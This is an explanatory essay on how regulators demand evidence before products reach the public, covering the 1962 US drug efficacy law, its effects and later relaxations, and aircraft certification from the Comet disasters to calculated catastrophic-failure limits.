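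Thalidomide also caused some harm in the United States. In April 1962 the FDA learned that Merrell had given the drug to over 1,000 doctors, when the agency had assumed a few dozen. Merrell could do this without first showing that the drug was safe, because that requirement applied to selling a drug and Merrell was giving it away. The company had told many of the doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. According to Swann, the doctors gave thalidomide to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, including more than 600 pregnant women, and many patients did not know that it was experimental. The FDA traced about 17 affected births in the country, about ten of which resulted from these samples.

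### A new law for a different problem

Kefauver's bill revived only after thalidomide became front-page news. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had seen the affected children in Germany, described them to a House committee in the spring of 1962. A few newspaper reports followed, but little else happened. In July, Kefauver's staff gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. Congress passed the amendments unanimously, and they became law on 10 October.

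The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) require the FDA to refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it will have the effect claimed on its label. The act defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. The FDA took years to settle what this meant in practice. The act also ended the automatic approval of new drugs when the FDA did not object, so a new drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

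| | 1906 act | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker had to show before sale | Nothing, though the label had to be truthful | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and has the effect claimed |
| Evidence required | None | Adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods | The same for safety, and well-controlled investigations for effect |
| Who judged | A court, after the sale had begun | The FDA | The FDA |
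| If the evidence was missing | The drug stayed on sale unless the government proved its case | The FDA could refuse the drug, but if it missed the deadline the maker could sell | The drug stayed off the market |

A duty to prove effectiveness would probably not have stopped thalidomide, which seems to have worked well as a sedative. *Two thalidomide disasters*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the FDA, points out that the main changes after the tragedy concerned effectiveness, although the agency had already been responsible for the safety of new drugs for more than twenty years. Some of the smaller changes did deal directly with the way Merrell had handed out its samples. Companies now had to report animal tests before trying a drug on people. Doctors testing the drug had to supervise their patients and, with some exceptions, obtain their consent, and they could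 not pass the drug on.

The requirement to prove effectiveness came from Kefauver's hearings and was already in a bill before Congress. It could also pass as a response to thalidomide, because Merrell's application contained the kind of testimonials Goodrich had complained about, and a company that has to run controlled trials will probably notice more side effects. An FDA history gives the agency's rationale, that "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective". Every drug carries some risk, and a patient who takes a useless one runs that risk without any benefit. FDA officials had already used a version of this argument against worthless cancer drugs.

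Nobody could make such a connection for the price measures, which had been Kefauver's original purpose. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, records that the bill had lost most of its provisions for increasing price competition by the time it passed. So the scandal was not enough to pass everything in the bill.

Historians disagree about how much the scandal mattered. According to the FDA's own history, the amendments came largely from the hearings, and the disaster compelled Congress to pass them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives more weight to the agency in *Reputation and Power* (2010). According to Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*, a review of the book by a former FDA employee, Carpenter thinks that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind both the 1938 and the 1962 laws, and that they shaped how the public understood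 each crisis. He calls the *Washington Post* story "a carefully timed leak". Before the elixir killed anyone, the agency already wanted the power to approve drugs. The press gave the elixir deaths limited coverage, which Carpenter connects with most of the victims being Black men, and sympathy grew only after an official report described the death of a young white girl.

The timing in 1962 supports Carpenter. The link between thalidomide and birth defects had been public since November 1961, and the bill moved only after Kefauver's staff leaked a heroine's story to a reporter. But the leak worked because it concerned a real disaster, and two years of testimony about bad trials had not been enough to pass the bill. Without Kefauver's hearings, Congress would probably still have acted on thalidomide. It could have fixed the obvious problem, the careless distribution of experimental drugs, without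 requiring makers to prove that their drugs worked.

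## Medicines since 1962: what counted as proof, and what it cost

The 1962 law also defined the required proof, *substantial evidence*, as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including tests on patients, that would let qualified experts "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

A claim can meet this standard even if most experts doubt it. The Senate committee considered a test that would have rejected such claims, but decided against it because experts often disagree about drugs. The experts who accept a claim must still base their conclusion on controlled investigations, and without these the claim fails no matter how many experts believe it.

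The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association emphasized the lenient half, arguing that a company could sell any drug that a substantial number of experts believed in. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware rejected that argument in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). The judge cited Kefauver's hearings, where a professor of pediatrics had pointed out that doctors relying on their impressions had believed in leeches for hundreds of years.

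### The 1970 regulation

The association was challenging a regulation in which the FDA had finally spelled out what makes an investigation adequate and well controlled. The FDA first issued the rules in September 1969, but the same court threw them out because the agency had given nobody a chance to comment. The FDA reissued them in May 1970. The current version, *Adequate and well-controlled studies* in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that the purpose of such a study is to distinguish a drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that gets better by itself, the placebo effect, or biased observation.

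The main requirement was a comparison. The 1970 regulation accepted four kinds of control: no treatment, a placebo (a dummy made to look like the drug), an established treatment, or the past record of similar patients. The last kind was for special cases such as acute leukemia in children, which was then so reliably fatal that a few long survivals would be evidence that a drug worked.

Investigators also had to assign patients to groups "in such a way as to minimize bias". The text did not mention randomization, the best way to do this, though today's version describes it as the ordinary method. Investigators had to take steps to reduce bias in patients and observers, but they did not have to use *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug. They had to describe the blinding only "if used".

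Finally, the plan for the study had to state its objective, what it would measure, and how the investigators would analyze the results. Choosing the measures in advance matters because an investigator who looks at enough of them will usually find one that flatters the drug. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking good on any one measure, and a trial records 20 unrelated measures, the chance that it looks good on at least one is

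1 − (39/40)²⁰ ≈ 0.40

The regulation allowed uncontrolled studies only as supporting evidence and excluded isolated case reports altogether. This ruled out the doctors' letters that companies had relied on in the 1950s. The FDA could waive a requirement that made no sense for a particular study. The Delaware court called the criteria minimal and noted that a study could meet them all and still be wrong, for example because the investigators had chosen the wrong patients.

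### Why two trials

The act uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA generally took to mean at least two successful trials. Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals* explains that the second trial was meant to guard against approving a drug that had succeeded once by chance.

Suppose a company compares an inert pill with a placebo. The two groups will still differ a little, because one of them will happen to contain more people who were about to recover anyway. A statistical test works out how often luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the trial. By convention, the result counts as significant if the answer is less than 5% of the time. The usual test is two-sided, which means that it counts differences in either direction, so half of these false alarms make the pill look harmful. The chance that an inert drug passes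 one trial in its favor is therefore

0.05 ÷ 2 = 0.025, or 1 in 40

and the chance that it passes two is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

This is the chance that an inert drug passes. People can easily confuse it with the chance that a drug that has passed is inert, which can be much higher because it also depends on how many inert drugs companies test. Suppose that, of 1,000 drugs, 900 are inert and 100 work, and that each trial detects a working drug 80% of the time.

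| | After one trial | After two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass | 80 | 64 |
| Inert drugs that pass | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| Share of passing drugs that are inert | 22% | 0.9% |

With these made-up but plausible numbers, more than a fifth of the drugs that pass a single trial do nothing. Requiring a second trial removes nearly all of them, but it also rejects 16 drugs that work, unless their makers try again, and every maker has to pay for the extra trial.

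The calculation assumes that the two trials fail independently. If patients in both trials can guess from side effects whether they are taking the real drug, both trials can go wrong in the same way, and repeating the trial won't help much. The calculation also assumes that the company ran only two trials. If it ran ten trials of an inert drug and showed the regulator the best two, the chance of at least two successes would be about 1 in 41, and the second trial would lose nearly all its benefit.

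### The drugs already on sale

The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Their makers had two years to find evidence that the drugs worked. In 1966 the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess these drugs. There were more than 3,400 of them, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*.

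The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013) describes how 180 specialists, in thirty panels, reviewed the drugs. They worked from what the makers sent them, the FDA's files, and the medical literature, and judged each use claimed on a drug's label separately. Of about 16,500 claims, 70% lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 drugs had it for every use on the label. But the panels rated only about 7% of the drugs ineffective, and most received intermediate ratings such as "probably effective" and "possibly effective".

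The FDA then had to turn these ratings into decisions. By 1984 it had dealt with 3,443 products as follows:

- 2,225 (65%) were effective
- 1,051 (31%) were not effective
- 167 (5%) were still pending.

The two sets of figures count slightly different things, but the jump from 7% to 31% probably has a lot to do with the burden of proof. The maker of a "possibly effective" drug had to produce a proper trial or stop selling it, and a trial was not worth paying for if the drug sold poorly. "Not effective" in the list above therefore means that nobody had supplied substantial evidence, and some of those 1,051 products may have worked.

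Hynson, Westcott & Dunning was one maker that resisted. It sold Lutrexin for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. Before the drug went on sale, the FDA had told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but the 1938 act did not let the agency refuse the drug for that reason. When the panels asked for evidence, Hynson sent a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It later sent more, but the FDA thought the evidence was still inadequate and withdrew the drug's approval without a hearing.

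The case reached the Supreme Court as *Weinberger v. Hynson* in 1973. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, accepted the FDA's standards as "amply justified". Congress had concluded, it said, that "impressions or beliefs of physicians, no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". The Court settled three practical points in the agency's favor:

1. The FDA could refuse a hearing to a maker that had no adequate and well-controlled study to discuss. Otherwise it would have had to hold thousands of pointless ones.
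2. A maker could not escape by arguing that experts generally recognized its drug as effective and that it was therefore no longer a "new drug" under the act. General recognition had to rest on substantial evidence too.
3. A single order could cover a drug and all its copies. By 1969 there were an estimated five identical or similar products for every drug with an application, and their makers would have gone on selling while the FDA fought them one at a time.

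Hynson itself still got its hearing, because a majority of the justices thought its studies might just be good enough to deserve one.

Even with these powers, the review has taken decades. According to a later case, *Warner-Lambert v. Heckler*, an administrative judge went through every study the makers of one group of drugs had submitted and found in April 1981 that none met the standard. The FDA did not issue its final decision on tablets combining estrogen with an androgen until 27 May 2026, more than 63 years after the act. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines and another on Donnatal, which combines a barbiturate with drugs that relax the gut. FDA policy allows these products to stay on sale in the meantime.

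The delay makes sense because it benefits companies whose drugs are already on the market. They keep earning money until regulators decide, and a well-run trial might only end sales sooner. A company waiting to sell a new drug has the same formal burden of proof, but it loses money every month that the evidence is missing, so it has good reason to hurry. Regulators who begin to demand proof for products already in wide use, as AI models now are, should expect this problem. The obvious remedy is to set a date after which products without evidence must leave the market, but that would also remove some products that work and that people depend on.

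### Peltzman's case against the law

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had made patients worse off. The number of new drugs had certainly fallen. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas counted 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not previously marketed) introduced in the United States from 1957 to 1961. They counted 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that.

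To estimate how much of this the law caused, Peltzman looked at how the number of new drugs before 1962 had varied with measures of demand for medicine, such as the number of prescriptions. He used that relationship to predict how many new drugs there would have been after 1962 without the law. The actual number was far lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

A drop like this would be welcome if the missing drugs were the useless ones, but Peltzman found little sign that they were. Ratings by hospitals, state assistance programs and an AMA council suggested that less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before the law and after it. He also reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they would have given up on the bad drugs as they learned from experience, and demand for new drugs would have fallen after a few years. Sales data showed that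 demand had hardly changed after four years.

According to the calculations summarized in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute, patients saved roughly $100 million a year by not buying ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The estimated net loss was about $250–350 million a year.

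The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962, and that the number of really important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that the choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant change. The agency also said that Americans were not missing any valuable drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this argument is nearly circular, because the FDA would count a drug as known to be effective only if the evidence met the agency's standard.

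Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that patients could get in Britain but not in America. Peltzman protested that he was not a pharmacologist and that many of the losses were drugs nobody had developed, which is a fair point. He did mention practolol, a British heart drug, which its maker withdrew from general use within a few years because it damaged some patients' eyes.

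Grabowski and his co-authors made a better objection to Peltzman's method. He had blamed the law for everything his model could not explain, but other things had changed as well. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, safety tests had become more elaborate for scientific reasons, and researchers may already have found the easier drugs. These changes should have affected Britain too, and Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell by a factor of about 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. Dividing one by the other gives a rough idea of what American regulation added:

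5.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.1

In their fuller models, regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, more than a third of the total increase. This comparison also has weaknesses. There were only two years of British figures from before the American law, and Britain had tightened its safety rules in 1963, though that would make the estimate too low, if anything. Peltzman seems to have been right that the law made new drugs much more expensive, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

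Some of the delay in getting new drugs to patients came from the way the FDA used its powers. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and Seidman's sources at the FDA attributed this to one official who distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, had found that Britain gained more from getting new drugs sooner than it lost through side effects. In 1974 he told senators that the FDA had improved markedly. Officials had an obvious reason to be cautious. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too frequent to count.

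The benefits are where I think Peltzman's argument is least convincing—or rather, where it assumes most.

His test of sales is reliable only if doctors can tell from their own patients whether a drug works, and if they could, nobody would need controlled trials. A doctor whose patients would have recovered anyway could prescribe a useless drug for decades and be pleased with it.

*Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is good evidence that delay can do great harm, but weaker evidence against requiring proof, because the main vaccines went through large randomized trials before Americans could get them.

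### How firm the standard is now

Since the 1990s, the United States has relaxed the standard in two main ways. *Accelerated approval*, which began in 1992, lets a company rely on a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that should predict a benefit to patients, such as tumor shrinkage, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Once the drug is on sale, the company has to run a trial to confirm the benefit. In 1997, Congress also allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence".

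Single trials have since become normal. Of the 37 novel drugs approved in 2022, 65% relied on one study (Schneider 2023, *More than half of novel drug approvals were based on single studies*). According to RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, about 10% of 210 drugs approved between 2018 and 2021 were approved despite a null finding in a main trial. Approving such drugs can be reasonable if the other evidence is good, but FDA-funded research found no consistent standard for these cases (Endpoints News, *When efficacy is borderline, FDA needs to get more consistent*).

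The journalists Jeanne Lenzer and Shannon Brownlee published the harshest assessment, a two-year investigation, in *The Lever* in 2025. They checked 429 drug approvals from 2013 to 2022 against four criteria: a control group, a second well-conducted trial, blinding, and an endpoint that patients would notice, such as fewer symptoms or a longer life. The National Center for Health Research's *FDA Approved — And Ineffective* summarizes their findings that 73% of the drugs failed at least one criterion and 39 drugs met none. Of 123 cancer drugs, only 2.4% met all four.

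These figures do not show that 73% of new drugs are useless. The law has not required a second trial since 1997, and even the 1970 regulation did not require blinding, which is often impractical with cancer drugs because side effects reveal who is taking them. Blinding also matters less when the endpoint is death. The 39 drugs that met none of the criteria are harder to defend. Tumors seldom shrink by themselves, so a trial without a control group can show that a drug shrinks them, but not that it extends patients' lives.

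Sometimes they do not. *FDA exposed*, Demasi's article on the investigation, gives the example of Copiktra, a blood cancer drug that the FDA approved in 2018 because it delayed the growth of the disease. Later data showed that patients taking it died 11 months earlier than those on a comparison drug. Another example is Elmiron, a drug for a painful bladder condition. The FDA approved it in 1996 but required the company to study whether it worked. The study took 18 years and found that Elmiron was no better than a placebo, but the drug stayed on the market.

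The FDA calls such cases "dangling approvals". The SGEM (2025), a medical podcast and blog, quotes the agency's head of oncology, Richard Pazdur, defending them on the grounds that a failed trial "doesn't mean a failed drug". He is right that a trial can miss a real effect, but the 1962 law required the maker to show that a drug worked, rather than requiring the FDA to show that it had failed. Accelerated approval brings back the problem the FDA had with the old drugs, because the maker is already selling the product when the evidence is due.

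In February 2026 the FDA went further. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in an opinion article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default for new drugs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) notes that this includes treatments for common diseases, where companies can most easily find enough patients for a second trial. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

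The change may be smaller than it sounds, because many drugs were already being approved on one trial. Makary and Prasad argue, according to BioPharma Dive, that companies and the FDA can now concentrate on designing one high-quality trial. One trial protects against chance results as well as two do only if its two-sided significance threshold is 0.125% instead of 5%. Even then, it would not protect against a problem peculiar to that trial, such as an unusual group of patients or a hospital's bad records.

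## Aircraft from the 1950s: from design rules to calculated failure rates

Before a new airliner carries passengers, regulators require evidence that it will almost never fail in a way that kills the people on board. A drug company can find out whether a drug works by giving it to a few thousand patients, but these failures are too rare to show up in any test an aircraft maker could afford. Since the 1960s, much of the evidence has therefore consisted of calculated failure rates. The best-known limit is that no one kind of catastrophic failure should happen more often than about once in a billion hours of flight.

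### Type certification

*Type certification* is premarket approval for the design of an aircraft. In the United States, the maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the two sides agree which rules apply and how the maker will show that the design meets them. The maker does the tests and analyses, and the FAA issues a type certificate if it accepts the results. Airlines cannot carry passengers in an aircraft whose design has no certificate, so delay is expensive for the maker, as with a new drug. Foreign regulators, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), also check American designs against their own rules.

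Regulators have long relied on manufacturers to do some of the checking. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how Britain did this. The government had handed most of the technical work to an Air Registration Board, whose 18 seats included four for airlines, four for aircraft makers and four for insurers. The board had only about 125 technical staff, and it approved some companies, including the aircraft maker de Havilland, to report on whether their own products met the requirements.

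Early rules were mostly prescriptive. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam or ride over the sprocket. An inspector could check this by looking. But the rule was no help with aircraft without chains, and it left designers little room to use a better idea.

The modern American rule for aircraft systems, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, sets a goal. The current text, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that any failure able to cause multiple deaths be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. A designer could use a guarded chain, a second chain or an electric motor, but would have to show that the chosen design met the requirement.

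### The Comet

The Comet, built by de Havilland, entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner with a pressurized cabin. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the pressure inside the cabin had to be much higher than outside. On every flight, the cabin swelled slightly as the plane climbed and shrank as it descended. Repeated loading like this can cause *fatigue*, in which a crack starts and slowly grows even though no single load comes close to breaking the metal.

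British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without lasting distortion. De Havilland went further and tested sections of the Comet's cabin to twice the working pressure. It mistakenly believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation reports that the Air Registration Board, which judged the evidence, and other experts shared this belief.

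On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The fleet stopped flying while de Havilland made changes to cover every cause that anyone had suggested, including fatigue in the wings but not in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. (A third had broken up in a storm near Calcutta in 1953, killing 43, and the storm is still the official cause.)

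The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* describes the tests that followed. Investigators put a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurized flights into a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. They used water, as boiler inspectors did, because a cabin pressurized with air would have burst violently. After another 1,830 cycles, or about 3,060 real and simulated flights in all, the cabin split at the corner of an escape-hatch window. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

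These figures were a shock because de Havilland had run its own fatigue test in 1953, after the Comet entered service, and that cabin had lasted 16,000 cycles. The company expected each aircraft to make 10,000 flights. But de Havilland had earlier taken the same cabin section to twice the working pressure. This overload had permanently changed the metal at the window corners, making the test cabin more resistant to fatigue than the cabins of Comets in service, which had not been through it.

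Walker (1956) concluded in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* that the fatigue life of cabins could be more critical than generally supposed. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. This was a better prescriptive rule, and it directly addressed de Havilland's mistake.

The British rules that applied to the Comet already required the probability of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote", and the FAA thinks the Comet failed to comply. The requirement was sound, but the evidence that the Comet met it was wrong. Section 25.1309 would not cover the Comet's cabin even today, because it applies to equipment and systems, while structures have their own rules. Those rules now require *damage tolerance*, meaning that a cracked structure must stay safe until an inspector has had a chance to find the crack.

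### Automatic landing and Concorde

New technology brought calculated failure rates into the rules. Before the 1950s, most aircraft systems were simple and self-contained. The main exception was the electrical supply, which many other systems depended on. Because the failure of one system seldom affected another, regulators could imagine each part failing in turn and check that the aircraft would survive.

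Vincent identifies the introduction of automatic landing in the early 1960s as the turning point. A system that lands an aircraft in fog depends on radio signals, sensors, computers, electrical power and the flight controls working together. If it fails just above the runway, the pilots may not notice in time to take over. Regulators did not have a long record of accidents on which to base detailed design rules, and the existing rules were too restrictive.

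They also could not forbid every dangerous combination of failures, because any aircraft will crash if enough parts fail at once. So they specified how unlikely a fatal combination must be and left the designer to do the analysis and tests needed to show that the system met that requirement.

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, had many more complex systems and sped up the change. The FAA's history of the method begins with Concorde, so the earlier role of automatic landing rests on Vincent's short but plausible account. In either case, makers wanted a way to get approval for designs that regulators could not judge under the old rules. The new approach gave them one, and they accepted a heavier burden of proof in return.

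### Where one in a billion comes from

According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the agency's 2024 guidance on section 25.1309, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, and decided that Concorde's systems should do no worse:

1 in 1 million × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million

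This allowance covered all the catastrophic failures that the systems could cause. *AMJ 25.1309*, the corresponding European guidance, explains why it was hard to use. Nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the target until engineers had analyzed all its systems together. The team designing the brakes needed a limit of its own. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had about 100 *failure conditions* that could be catastrophic, such as losing all the cockpit displays in cloud, and gave each an equal share:

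1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

According to the European guidance, the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". The FAA first adopted the British approach in guidance it issued in 1982.

Vincent starts from a different number, about four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four in 10 million, and he explains the target of one in 10 million as a deliberate improvement. The two figures cover different decades, and the FAA's is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for severe accidents, while Vincent does not specify severity. Since the Concorde standard dates from the 1960s, the FAA's account is probably closer to how regulators first reached the target, and Vincent's may be a later justification for keeping it. If the FAA is right, the target only stopped systems from becoming more dangerous, but on Vincent's figures it required them to become four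 times as safe.

The limit is also less strict than it sounds. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 60,000 hours each, or 60 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to cause 0.06 accidents in that time, so it would probably never happen. But 100 such conditions would cause about six accidents. The FAA says that proper assessments are conservative enough to make up for this. It also warns that the figure is an aid to judging designs, not the accident rate it expects.

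Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis*, a 2022 draft of the current guidance, sets out the scale:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours, with no calculation required |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
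| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their jobs properly, or a few people may be seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion, and never from a single failure |

### A system safety assessment, step by step

The document in which a maker shows that a system meets these limits is a *system safety assessment*. Take a simplified example, a display that shows pilots whether the wings are level. Two separate channels supply it, each with its own sensor and computer, and either is enough. The FAA outlines a process that would go roughly as follows:

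1. The engineers describe the display, what it is for, and everything it connects to, including the electrical supply.
2. They list the ways in which it could fail and grade each by its effect, which is called a *functional hazard assessment*. Losing the display on a clear day is much less serious than losing it in cloud, where the pilots cannot see the horizon. A display that is wrong but looks normal may be worse than a blank one.
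3. They agree with the FAA on what evidence it will accept. For a simple system much like one already in wide use, engineering judgment and a good service record may be enough. A complex system that could cause a catastrophe usually needs a detailed analysis with numbers.
4. They trace the causes in both directions. A *fault tree* starts from the catastrophe, such as losing the display in cloud, and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A *failure modes and effects analysis* starts from each part and works up to what happens if it fails.
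5. They put failure rates into the fault tree, calculate how often the catastrophe would happen, and compare the result with the limit.
6. They look for anything that could make supposedly separate failures happen together.
7. They combine the results with those for other systems, and record the maintenance checks and crew procedures that the result depends on.

The FAA can reject the assessment at the end, so a maker usually benefits from settling the method early. The steps are only guidance, and a maker may propose another way to show that it meets section 25.1309.

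### When two failures have the same cause

Suppose that each channel of the display fails once in 100,000 flight hours, that both are working at the start of a one-hour flight, and that losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both during the flight is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

which is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that 1% of the failures affect both channels, perhaps because water can leak onto the two computers. The chance of losing both from such a shared cause is

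1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

which is a hundred times worse than the limit. The two channels are as reliable as before, but a small error in the assumption that they are independent has made the calculated risk wrong by a factor of a thousand. To stay within the limit, no more than about one failure in 10,000 could affect both.

Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. The FAA lists many possible sources, including fires, leaking fluids, a lost electrical supply, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems, and maintenance mistakes. A design mistake can be especially dangerous because identical computers running the same software will all have it, so adding another one would not help.

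Makers look for common causes in three ways. They check each zone of the aircraft to see what is installed close together. They consider which systems outside events such as bird strikes, lightning and burst tires could damage. They also examine whether shared design, manufacturing or maintenance could cause separate channels to fail together. In the example, they might find the leak and move one computer.

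The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure if the maker cannot show that they are independent. The leak would therefore violate the separate ban on catastrophes from a single failure, even if the maker argued that leaks are rare. This safeguard is important because the calculation is most likely to be wrong about this kind of event.

### Why testing cannot prove the limit

Why not just fly the aircraft and count the failures? Suppose a dangerous failure happens at a constant rate *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is

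e^(−rn)

If that chance is 5%, then *rn* is about 3. So if a test runs for *n* hours without a failure, the highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is about

3/n

To show in this way that the rate is below one in a billion, the maker would need

3 ÷ (1/1,000,000,000) = 3 billion hours

without a single failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take about 3,400 years. One failure would make the test longer still, and if engineers changed the design halfway through, the hours already flown might no longer count.

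The Comet shows how little ordinary service experience can prove about rare failures. When the fleet was grounded in April 1954, Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours. Even if none had crashed, that record could have ruled out only a crash rate worse than about one in 8,000 hours. A new aircraft type can serve well for years and still have a fault that will destroy one aircraft every few million hours.

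Testing is much more useful for individual parts. To show that a display channel fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, a maker needs about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, which it could get by running 100 units for about four months. The calculation then combines the failure rates of two channels, each high enough to test, into a very small rate for both failing. But this only works if the channels fail independently, which testing cannot easily establish either. To show that fewer than one failure in 10,000 affects both channels, the maker would have to observe about 30,000 failures, none of them shared. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would again take 3 billion hours.

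### What regulators accept instead

The case for a one-in-a-billion failure rate therefore rests partly on the design. The FAA requires makers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and to combine several protections, such as backups, physical separation between those backups, crew warnings, and spare strength. Checking that two cables are separated is much easier than measuring the probability of a fire that damages both.

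Software and complex electronics need other evidence, because their worst faults are usually design mistakes rather than worn-out parts. Tests can cover everything a simple system might do. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can identify all its possible states, or impractical, because there are too many. Manufacturers instead use *development assurance*, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, the design and its implementation. The process has to be stricter when a mistake could have worse effects.

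Development assurance is good evidence of careful work but less direct evidence that the product is safe, because a product can meet requirements that are wrong, as with the Dayton sprinklers. Development assurance is probably the weakest part of the case that a very complex system is safe, though it is hard to see what could replace it.

Pilot error is also difficult to include in the calculation, and the FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate how often crews will make mistakes. Manufacturers may generally assume that the crew will respond correctly if a warning is clear and the response does not require unusual skill or too much work. This assumption failed on the Boeing 737 MAX.

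Because of these gaps, the FAA treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment. A calculated rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. The maker also has to justify its data and assumptions. If it cannot check an important assumption, it should add a safety margin or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. For a new system, the maker might begin with frequent maintenance checks and make them less frequent once it has enough data from real flights.

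### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

In August 2024 the FAA changed section 25.1309, mainly to deal with *latent failures*, which nobody notices when they happen. A broken backup is a typical example, because the aircraft flies normally without it until the main system also fails.

The old calculation could hide this danger in an average. Suppose two locks stop a part from moving in flight, and the aircraft crashes if both fail. One lock fails without any warning, and at any given time one aircraft in ten is flying with it broken. The other lock fails once in 100 million hours. The average risk is

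1/10 × 1/100,000,000 = 1 in 1 billion

so the design passes. But a tenth of the fleet is always one failure away from a crash, and the passengers on those aircraft face ten times the average risk.

The FAA now requires makers to remove serious hidden failures where practical, and otherwise to keep the time they go unnoticed as short as possible. This requirement does not apply if the system would meet the main limits even with the hidden failure present. If a hidden failure and one other could together cause a catastrophe, the maker must show that adding further protection is impractical and must also meet two more limits. The probability that the hidden failure is present may be no more than 1 in 1,000, and once it is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe may be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The locks in the example would exceed the 1-in-1,000 limit by a factor of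 a hundred.

Meeting both limits exactly would still not be enough:

1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 100 million

The main limit of one in a billion still applies, so the design has to do ten times better than this overall.

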